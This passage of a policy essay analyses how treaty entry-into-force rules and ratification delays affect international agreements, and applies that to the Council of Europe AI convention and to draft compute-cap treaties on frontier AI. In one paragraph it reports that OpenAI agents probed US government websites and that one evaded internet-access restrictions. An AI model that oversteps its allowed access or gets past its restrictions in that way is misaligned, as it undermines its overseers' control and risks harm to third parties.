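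The Chemical Weapons Convention also had penalties, and in 1997 they put pressure on the United States, which had pushed for them. President Clinton had sent the convention to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate did not vote in September 1996 as planned because the Secretary of State asked the majority leader, Trent Lott, to cancel the vote. By April 1997, more than 65 states had ratified, and the convention would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States, The Independent reported.

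The resolution before the Senate had 33 conditions. Senators had agreed on 28 of them, and the supporters of the convention wanted to remove the other five. Two of these would have made American ratification wait for other states:

- Condition 29 required the President to certify that Russia had ratified, had complied with two earlier agreements on chemical weapons and had ceased all chemical weapons activities.
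- Condition 30 required ratification by every state with an offensive chemical weapons programme, including China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, and by other state sponsors of terrorism.

President Clinton argued that the best way to get Russia to ratify was for the United States to do so first, and that refusing would give Russian hardliners an excuse to hold out. Supporters of the convention in the Senate repeated this argument against condition 29, according to the Congressional Record (1997), and added that condition 30 would let the worst governments decide when the United States could join. Their opponents had a recent counterexample in START II, a nuclear weapons agreement. The United States had ratified it in the hope that Russia would follow, but Senator Rod Grams pointed out in the Congressional Record that Russia had still not done so more than 15 months later.

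A difference between the two treaties strengthens Clinton's argument. START II was between two countries, so Russia lost nothing under it by waiting and could try to get better terms. The chemical convention was about to take effect without Russia, and states outside it would have no say in how it worked.

States that stayed out of the convention would also lose trade. Senator Paul Wellstone listed the consequences for the United States in the Congressional Record. It would have no seat on the executive council for at least a year, and no American could work as an inspector. From 29 April, American companies would need certificates from foreign buyers to export certain chemicals, and a complete ban on trade in some of them would follow after three years. The chemical industry stood to lose as much as $600 million in sales. Another supporter of the convention noted that American negotiators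 had fought for these restrictions to put pressure on hostile states.

The debate also gave some sign of whether the senators were really waiting. Senator Joseph Biden remarked that the colleagues who wanted hostile states to join the convention first also argued that those states' membership would make it worthless. Senator James Inhofe said he would not want to ratify unless those states did, and that even then he would not trust them, so the condition was at most one of his several objections. Grams, by contrast, intended to vote for the convention if the conditions stayed, which is closer to what a government that is really waiting would say.

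On 24 April the Senate voted 71 to 29 to remove condition 30. It also removed condition 29 and the other three, then consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26. To win consent, the administration had to accept the 28 remaining conditions, which Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described as covering "virtually every issue of interest and concern". Clinton also promised Lott in a letter to consider withdrawing if members used the convention to spread chemical weapons technology, and The Independent credits that letter with winning Lott's vote. According to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997), one of the 28 conditions forbade the United States to accept any Russian attempt to make ratification depend on American financial guarantees.

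The day after the Senate's vote, Russia's parliament postponed ratification, citing "very difficult economic conditions" (RFE/RL 1997). It ratified in November, a little over six months after the United States. That fits Clinton's prediction, although Russia also had its own reasons to want a say in the new organisation. Condition 29 would also have required the President to certify that all Russian chemical weapons activity had ended, so Russian ratification alone would not have been enough. Under condition 30, the United States would still be outside the convention today, since North Korea has never joined.

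### Paying a pivotal state

Once the Kyoto Protocol depended on Russia's ratification, the Russian government could ask for something in return. It had little reason to fear the protocol's limits, which allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in 1990. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that Russia's emissions had since fallen by half with the collapse of Soviet industry, so the country could earn billions of dollars by selling the quotas it did not need. The commentary said the protocol gave Russia valuable leverage in its talks with the European Union about joining the World Trade Organization (WTO).

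The EU enlargement commissioner, Günter Verheugen, told a German parliamentary hearing that Russia might be trying to get the Union to relax its demands and then offer Kyoto as compensation, according to Down To Earth's *Kyoto salvation via WTO?*. On 21 May 2004 the EU and Russia signed an agreement that ended six years of talks on Russia's WTO membership. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the EU dropped its demand that Russia raise its low domestic energy prices to world levels, and Russia pledged to move ahead with ratification.

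President Putin denied that the two issues were linked. The Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia’s WTO bid* reports that in the same appearance he said the European Union "has met us halfway" on the WTO and that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto. The denial is hard to believe, but it may have been useful to both sides, since neither wanted other countries to think that ratifications could be traded for concessions.

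The European Union took some risk by signing first, because Putin gave no timetable. Russia's government sent the protocol to parliament on 7 October, and parliament approved it within weeks, as RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004) describes. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, almost four years after the American refusal. Russia could not join the WTO until 2012, because it still needed other members' agreement.

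The deal secured Russia's ratification, but it had another drawback besides the energy concession. Russia's unused quotas came from factories that had already closed, so Russia could sell them without cutting anything, while the buyers could emit more. Critics therefore called the quotas "hot air". Russia's ratification did very little to reduce Russian emissions, but it was valuable because it made the other countries' commitments binding.

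Russia was not waiting for any other state to ratify, so a simultaneous deposit would not have helped. If the threshold had been 40 per cent, the countries that had ratified by 2004 would already have met it, and Russia would have had much less bargaining power.

### Starting again without the missing state

The other eleven signatories of the Trans-Pacific Partnership could not bring the United States back with any concessions they were willing to offer. They also could not meet the 85 per cent threshold without it, because the American economy was larger than all of theirs combined. They therefore negotiated a new agreement that kept most of the old text, and signed it in Santiago on 8 March 2018.

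The new rule required ratification by six signatories or half of them and had no GDP condition, according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. Any six of the eleven were enough, so no single state could block the agreement. It entered into force on 30 December 2018, less than ten months after signing and 23 months after the American withdrawal. The United Kingdom has since joined, bringing the membership back to twelve, and the members produce 14.4 per cent of world output.

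The eleven lost the access to the American market that had attracted several of them. They also suspended about twenty provisions, many of which the United States had wanted, but could revive them if it returned. Renegotiation was possible because a trade agreement benefits its members even when a large economy stays out. Vietnam, for example, can sell more to Japan under lower tariffs whatever the United States does. The signatories of the test ban treaty could copy the procedure, but a ban among states that have no nuclear weapons would add little to what they have already promised.

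### How much was due to the remedy

Governments that already want a treaty may find a remedy easily, and the remedy then gets credit for a success that would have happened anyway. The remedy's effect is most doubtful for the Paris Agreement. Each country set its own emissions target, so joining committed it to less than a negotiated limit would have, and Obama could join without asking the Senate. The joint deposit probably saved some months and encouraged other governments to hurry, but it did not keep the United States in the agreement. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although 194 of the 198 parties to the climate convention are still members, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*.

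The Montreal Protocol took effect on the first date its text allowed, a year before the import ban had to apply. The first members therefore joined before the ban had blocked any sales. They may have joined because they expected the ban, or because they wanted to protect the ozone layer and thought substitutes for CFCs would soon be available. The ban better explains why other countries joined later, when a large market was closing to them.

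The deadline visibly affected the American debate on chemical weapons. The Senate had left the convention without a final vote for more than three years, then voted five days before the convention took effect. But the United States had decided in 1985 to destroy its chemical munitions with or without a treaty, so ratification required little beyond what it was already doing. The penalties got a mostly willing state to act on time. They had less immediate effect on Russia, which let the same deadline pass, probably because destroying the world's largest stockpile would be very expensive.

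START I offers the strongest evidence that a remedy changed a government's decision. Ukraine's parliament had attached conditions to ratification that the other parties could not accept, and it withdrew them after Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on compensation and assurances in January 1994. Without those terms, Ukraine might have kept its claim to the weapons, and Russia would have gone on withholding its instrument of ratification. Both remedies were needed, because the compensation changed Ukraine's decision and the joint exchange of instruments made it safe for all parties to go ahead.

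Russia's decision on Kyoto is harder to judge. Russia stood to gain money from the protocol and had to do nothing in return, so it might well have ratified eventually without the European concession. However, Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, was campaigning against the protocol and compared it to the "gulag", according to the Jamestown Foundation, and most observers expected Putin to leave it unratified. The concession probably determined whether Russia ratified, and at the least it brought the decision forward.

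These six cases also make the remedies look too good because they all ended in a working treaty. In 1926 Britain proposed to eleven other states that they ratify the arms convention simultaneously, and the plan failed because not all of them were ready. By contrast, Hangzhou involved two states and Budapest five, and the five had been negotiating the terms of the exchange for more than two years.

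## AI treaties so far: who has signed, who has ratified and what the drafts say

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on artificial intelligence, which has not yet entered into force. It places almost no limits on the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Researchers have drafted stricter treaties that would limit this development, but no government has adopted one.

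### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. On 5 September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The European Union and nine states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, signed that day. Eunews reported that the Council's Secretary General said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly.

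The first ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention took twenty months and came from the European Union on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, and there are now 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's list shows the European Union as the only party, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no second ratification in late October 2026. The convention is not yet in force, although some web pages state that it is.

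The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to LexBlog, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the fifth ratification came on 10 March, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 July.

The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from Council members. Fifteen of the signatories are members, and any three of them would meet that condition, so no state is pivotal. For example, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force without any of the larger signatory states.

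### What the convention leaves out

Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and give those affected by an AI system's decisions a way to complain. But the Council of Europe says the convention "does not regulate technology". It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

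The convention sets no limit on how large or capable an AI system may become. A party could let a company train the most powerful model in the world without breaching the convention. Authorities may ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but they are not required to.

Under Article 3, which Lagen.nu reproduces, each party can choose how to deal with the risks that private companies create, but must declare its choice. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles directly to companies, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024.

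The negotiators accepted these gaps as part of a compromise. Hoxtell (2025) writes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. The Commission and many EU members, including France, Germany and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The United States wanted to regulate only governments' own use of AI, partly because Congress had not settled its approach to companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported its request for flexibility. Civil society groups warned that the result might be a declaration of principles with little binding force.

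The negotiators accepted weaker obligations to attract more states, and so far the convention has 21 signatures and one ratification. This is only one treaty after two years, but it fits the finding of Bernauer and colleagues that demanding obligations are not the main obstacle to ratification. Hoxtell thinks the convention's value will depend on whether states outside Europe ratify it. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed but not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations.

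### Are the signatories waiting for each other?

No signatory of the convention appears to have named a state it wants to see ratify first, and no declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database makes a commitment depend on another state.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, draws on an essay by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to discuss possible reasons for the delay. One is that, before ratifying, a government may have to consult its ministries, check its existing laws, prepare new ones and win a vote in parliament.

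The other possible reason is closer to waiting for other states. Once the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties would interpret it and monitor how states apply it. The conference could not punish anyone, but over time it might narrow governments' freedom to write their own AI rules. Portfolio suggests governments may be especially wary of this if their competitors are not accepting similar duties at the same pace. That is a reasonable guess, but the article names no government that has given this reason.

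Fear of being first is also a poor explanation because a country would lose little by going first. If the United Kingdom ratified along with three small European states and the convention entered into force without the United States, British companies could still train any model they liked, and the government could choose how to deal with the risks. The United Kingdom would lose far less than a cotton-producing country that accepted the eight-hour day before its rivals.

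The European Union's ratification supports the simpler explanation. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew during the negotiations that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. The Union already had the necessary law, so it could ratify without waiting for anyone, while other signatories may have to write such a law first. For the same reason, its decision is weak evidence of whether it would ratify first if a treaty required a real sacrifice.

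Most signatories seem slow to ratify the AI convention, but not unusually slow yet. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force, although it needed 65 ratifications and the AI convention needs only five. The United States may be a different case because its government has changed. Biden administration officials saw the convention as a way to build agreement among democracies and to compete with China. The Trump administration has shown much less interest in restricting AI.

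### A draft that any two states could start

Two drafts would limit frontier AI directly by restricting training, the process in which a developer adjusts an AI system using large amounts of data. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, because nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training. Both set the main limit at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

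The treaty proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. For each later state, it would take effect 30 days after that state deposited its ratification. The Secretary-General of the United Nations would be the depositary. A party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

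Any two states could bring this treaty into force, so no government could block it. But if the United States and Norway were the first two, the United States would have to respect the limit while China could ignore it. The draft does not protect large states against this, so the United States and China would have to deposit their ratifications together or attach conditions to them. The draft does not explain how the depositary should count conditional ratifications.

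The gas protocol of 1925 had a similarly easy start, but it required little of its members in peacetime. From the first day, Miotti's treaty would prohibit developing, possessing and using AI systems above the limit, so the first members would have to give up systems that their companies already sold. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. With no international inspectors at first, members would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate later about an agency to check the reports.

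### A draft built around two states

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) build their treaty around the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction. They think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer somewhere else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

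Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Existing models could stay in use, but the agreement would limit how much further training developers could give them, so states would give up less by joining than under the 2023 draft. States would also have to move their AI chips into monitored buildings, except for groups of chips no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Some research on more capable AI would become illegal.

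MIRI's *Summary* goes through the draft agreement's fifteen articles, none of which is devoted to signature, ratification or entry into force. Under the last article, which covers withdrawal, a state must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable.

Several of its duties nevertheless depend on the date it enters into force. Within 120 days of that date, each party must find its large chip clusters, move them into monitored facilities and hand over a register of them. The date also determines which models count as existing ones, and the first review conference would take place three years after it.

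Without a rule for when the treaty takes effect, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and every negotiating state would have to ratify first. MIRI describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other countries would join later. If only the United States and China negotiated it, both would have to ratify before either was bound, as a cautious government would want. If forty states negotiated it, any one of them could block it. A single sentence naming the United States and China as the states that must ratify would avoid this problem.

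The rest of the draft makes both countries indispensable in any case. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus and pay for its regular budget. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site for every training run above 10²² operations and approve it in writing. If other states brought the agreement into force without one of the two, nobody could lawfully carry out such a run until that country joined, unless the agreement's technical body made an exception.

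Smaller states would pay nothing towards the regular budget, but they would have less control. An amendment would take effect once the members of the Executive Council agreed on it, apparently for every party. A parliament that ratified the agreement would therefore accept future changes it had not seen, which could slow ratification in states that guard their independence.

Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow the two leaders, partly because the agreement would disadvantage those that stayed out. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Like the Montreal Protocol's import ban, this restriction would put pressure on outsiders only once enough countries had joined. The agreement would go further by allowing parties, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if there was credible evidence that any state,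 member or not, was trying to build superintelligence.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is hard to fit into any starting rule. China regards the island as part of its territory and would hardly accept it as a separate party, so a rule that counts or names states could not include the most important manufacturer. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

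| Treaty | What would start it | Could it start without the United States and China? | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Five ratifications, three from Council members | Yes | None |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | Any two ratifications | Yes | 10²⁴ operations |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 | No rule in the text; by default, all negotiating states must ratify | No, if both negotiate it | 10²⁴ operations |

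### Steps before a treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. An appendix therefore describes a path towards it, which they present as one hypothetical scenario and do not recommend as a plan. The first four of its six stages lead up to the agreement:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries start tracking chips.
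2. Their officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on the most important AI systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them, while other states make commitments of their own.
4. The agreement takes effect.

The remaining stages concern what the world would do with the time gained, mainly research on making superintelligence safe. None of the six stages includes ratification. The path goes straight from negotiation to implementation, although many of the treaties described above stalled between the two.

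The appendix does include preparations before entry into force. Governments would already be tracking clusters equivalent to more than 1,000 H100 chips, and AI companies could install monitoring equipment early. On the treaty's first day, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000. They would reach those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Such preparations would make the wait for ratification less harmful, as under START I and the test ban treaty, but the 2025 draft could not oblige anyone to make them before it entered into force.

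### Where governments and companies stand

The United States and China have taken what resembles an early step on this path. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel and the dialogue can help prevent misunderstandings, but they don't commit either government to limit AI.

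Trump has rejected such limits. In late September, CBS News and the Associated Press quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI. Taken literally, "never" is an unconditional refusal that would hold even if China slowed down first. But Trump may change his mind, and he may have been speaking mainly to American companies and voters.

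On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it needs no ratification, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

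Some of these companies want more coordination than the government does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The first is the only one Anthropic committed to doing without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

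A company loses relatively little by admitting evaluators if its rivals refuse to do the same, but slowing down alone could lose it customers, investors and its technical lead. Amodei's proposal therefore separates what a company can safely do alone from what it would do only with others. A government in an assurance game should reason the same way, though a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also call for coordination.

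In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Unlike a conditional ratification, this condition depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, and it does not commit Anthropic to pause if they pause. If every company adopted the same rule, at most one at a time could be far enough ahead to pause, and none would pause in a close race.

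OpenAI nevertheless acted alone that September, suspending training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It did so after its agents had probed American government websites and one had evaded restrictions on internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that depends on its own systems and not on what its rivals do.

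## How waiting could affect a treaty on frontier AI development

A treaty limiting frontier AI could stall even if the United States and China both signed it. If one of them stopped training larger systems while the other carried on, the one that stopped would lose its lead or fall further behind. Each government knows that both face this risk, so each could sign, which commits it to little, and then wait for the other to ratify.

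The argument is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about what a government would lose by going first and about whether the two governments want such a treaty at all.

### What a country loses by going first

Whether the first country to ratify loses anything depends on the treaty's rule for entering into force. Under Miotti's draft, which takes effect once any two states ratify, the United States could be bound while China was not. If the treaty takes effect only when both have ratified, the first can keep training AI models until the second ratifies. A government that still held back would need a reason other than the risk of being bound before its rival, as China does with the test ban treaty.

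When going first does carry a risk, the size of that risk depends partly on whom frontier AI endangers. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the fishing game, each side got 5 if both held back and 0 if neither did. If only one side held back, it got −3 and the other got 7. Suppose these are now the payoffs from a race to build a very powerful AI system, except that any country that races has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case its payoff is −10.

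A country that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of getting 7 and a 20 per cent chance of an accident that gives it −10, or 3.6 on average. It would get 5 if both countries held back, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. If the accident harms only the country that built the system, a country that holds back alone loses 3 when its rival succeeds and nothing when its rival fails, or 2.4 on average. If the accident harms both countries, holding back alone is worse, because the cautious country loses 10 when its rival fails.

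| Danger from racing | Other holds back: hold back / race | Other races: hold back / race | How sure a country must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 7 | −3 / 0 | It should race in any case |
| 20%, to the builder only | 5 / 3.6 | −2.4 / −2 | More than 22% |
| 20%, to both countries | 5 / 3.6 | −4.4 / −3.6 | More than 36% |

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. With a payoff of −10 for an accident, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of an accident exceeds about 12 per cent. With −100, this happens at about 2 per cent, and above about 3 per cent a country does better to hold back whatever its rival does. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If a government accepted this figure and put the payoff from an accident at −10, it would be in a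 prisoner's dilemma. If it put the payoff at −100, it would do better to hold back even while its rival raced, so it would have no reason to wait.

Officials have expressed both a belief that a lead in AI is decisive and a fear of losing control of the technology. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". At the same press conference, he said that the technology "may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). That month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, though the blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that it did not call for slowing down.

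### Whether the two governments want a treaty

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The stalling argument leaves out this difference and treats the two countries as equals. Under a common limit on training, the United States would lose its lead, while China would avoid a race that it may lose.

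American officials who expect to win might therefore value a race between the two countries at 6 instead of 0. They would then prefer the race to a treaty worth 5, even if China ratified. Frudd reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump declared in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a government that holds this view would not ratify just because China did.

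The day after the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. Neither government has said what the other would have to do for it to limit its own training, so there is no sign yet of a real waiting policy.

So far the two countries have agreed mainly on matters that do not affect the race. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition". According to VOA, no written statement after the talks mentioned this understanding. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had similarly agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls that agreement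 the most significant result of talks that had otherwise achieved little.

China may be reluctant for a different reason than the United States. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but take superintelligence less seriously. A government that shared this view would have less reason to fear that an American lead would be decisive. It would also see less need for a strict limit, and might ratify a weaker treaty more readily than a strong one.

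### What three years of delay would do

A few years of waiting would change what a limit on AI training means, whereas the 1996 nuclear test ban still prohibits the same thing because nuclear explosions have not changed.

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that systems can complete half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the American research group METR estimated that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

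Suppose three years pass between signature and entry into force. The length of the tasks AI can complete would grow 512-fold in that time if it doubled every four months, and about 35-fold if it doubled every seven. If AI could complete a two-day task when governments signed, then by the time the treaty took effect it could complete a task of about four working years at the faster rate, or about fourteen working weeks at the slower rate.

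These figures show what is at stake, but they are poor forecasts. Changing the doubling time by three months changes the result almost fifteenfold, and if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold over the same period. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. The trend also depends on companies continuing to buy far more chips each year. Finally, a system's danger does not increase in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

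The longer ratification took, the more capable the systems a fixed compute limit would allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. At that rate, after three years their limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow systems as capable as those that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ when governments signed. To keep the maximum ability the same, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²².

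The rule on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 processors unmonitored because they are too slow to be dangerous. Even at their full rated speed, which real training does not reach, 16 H100s would need two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations used to train a given system. After three years of improvements in training methods, they could train an equally capable system in 27 days. Keeping the rule as strict as it was originally would then require monitoring every H100.

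Progress might also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate reduced the operations required about sevenfold on its own. Their agreement would restrict research into such methods and let a technical body lower the limits quickly, but the restrictions would not apply and the body would not exist until the agreement took effect. Negotiators could instead write a limit that falls threefold every year from the date of signature. This schedule would probably be too strict or too loose, but it would be closer to the right level than a fixed limit.

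There would also be many more chips to find. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI institute, estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100 equivalents. At that rate, it would exceed 600 million after three more years. Growth may be slowing, since Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Even at that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would be almost 16 times larger after three years.

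### Why a known deadline encourages a rush

Scher and colleagues' draft spares models that exist when the agreement enters into force and limits further training of them to 10²³ operations. A company that expected the agreement to start on 1 July would therefore want to finish its largest training run by 30 June. Companies could complete more such runs if the wait were longer and the date more certain. Each country would encourage its own companies to hurry if it saw the other's doing so.

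The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by measuring CFC consumption against 1986, the year before governments signed it. A company could not earn a larger allowance by producing more while it waited. An AI treaty could similarly protect only the models that existed at signature. But after three years, companies and public services would depend on newer models that the treaty would require them to give up. Ratification would become more disruptive each year, and parliaments might refuse it for that reason alone.

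The interim obligation would restrain signatories only weakly. On Bradley's narrow reading, an ordinary training run would not defeat the treaty's purpose, because the country could still respect the limit afterwards. A run that produced superintelligence would defeat it, but nobody can tell in advance which run will do so. Negotiators could remove this doubt by explicitly barring signatories from exceeding a given number of operations before the treaty enters into force. Governments might then take longer to sign.

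### Which states the starting rule should require

A rule that the treaty takes effect only after both the United States and China ratify it would protect each from being bound without the other. The rule would name far fewer states than the 44 whose ratification the test ban treaty requires, and no third country could hold up the treaty to demand concessions. But either the United States or China could block the treaty permanently, and the other states could not bring it into force without renegotiating.

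A threshold based on computing power would be more flexible but harder to set correctly. Epoch estimates that the United States has about 72 per cent of computing power, China about 10 per cent and all other countries about 18 per cent. The United States could meet an 80 per cent threshold without China if other countries with 8 per cent between them also ratified. The treaty would then bind the United States but not China. China could not bring the treaty into force without the United States, because all countries other than the United States have only about 28 per cent between them.

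China's ratification would be needed only if the threshold were above 90 per cent of computing power. The United States and China together have 82 per cent, so the treaty would also need several other countries, and any group of them with 10 percentage points could block it. A threshold based on computing power therefore cannot require both leading countries to ratify without also giving some of the others a veto.

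Governments would also disagree about what to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and those rented abroad. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that China hosted 15 per cent of the performance of the world's large chip clusters that it had counted. Under a 90 per cent threshold, China would have a veto if the treaty used the figure for clusters, but not if it used the figure for ownership.

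Rented chips make the choice of method more important. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that remote access to data centres abroad provides about a fifth of China's available computing power. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips in Malaysia, a rule based on location counts those chips towards Malaysia's share, while a rule based on use counts them towards China's.

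Countries' shares of computing power also change while a treaty awaits ratification. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing Epoch's figures, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. A treaty could fix each country's share in an annex at signature, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990 emissions, but negotiators would then have to agree on the numbers that determined who held a veto.

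A simple count of states would be the easiest rule to administer, but it would protect the leading countries least. The treaty could enter into force with twenty ratifications, none of them from the United States, China or any other country that trains frontier systems. A count works for the Council of Europe's convention because a state gives up little by joining early.

The two leading countries could combine such a count with conditional instruments. The American instrument might state that it would take effect once China deposited its own, and lapse if China had not done so within twelve months. China's instrument would set the same terms for the United States. Because each condition depends on the other instrument being deposited rather than taking effect, the two conditions could not create a permanent deadlock.

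The expiry date would help with limits that weaken over time. If a limit became three times weaker each year, an instrument that expired after twelve months could not bring into force a limit more than three times weaker than the one the legislature had approved. The expiry date would also prevent a government from citing for decades a condition it no longer expected to be met, as France could with the hours convention.

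But a reluctant government could let the time run out. Even if two governments were willing, their ratifications might not overlap. If the American instrument expired in December and China deposited its own in February, neither would take effect until Washington renewed its approval. Because there are legal doubts about conditional ratification, the treaty itself would need to allow such instruments and specify how the depositary counts them.

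| Starting rule | Could it start without China? | Could it start without the United States? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China named | No | No | Either can block it for good |
| 80% of computing power | Yes | No | The outcome depends on how governments count chips |
| Any twenty states | Yes | Yes | It may bind none of the countries that train frontier AI |
| Any twenty states, with conditional instruments from the two leaders | Yes, but the United States would not be bound | Yes, but China would not be bound | The instruments can expire at different times |

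The best rule for the limits on training is to require ratification by the two countries by name, because this directly addresses the fear of being bound alone and because changes in market shares could not unexpectedly affect when the limits start. Everything else, including chip registers, inspections and accident notification, could start once a set number of countries had ratified, so that a refusal by one of the two would not stop the preparations.

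### Depositing together and starting early

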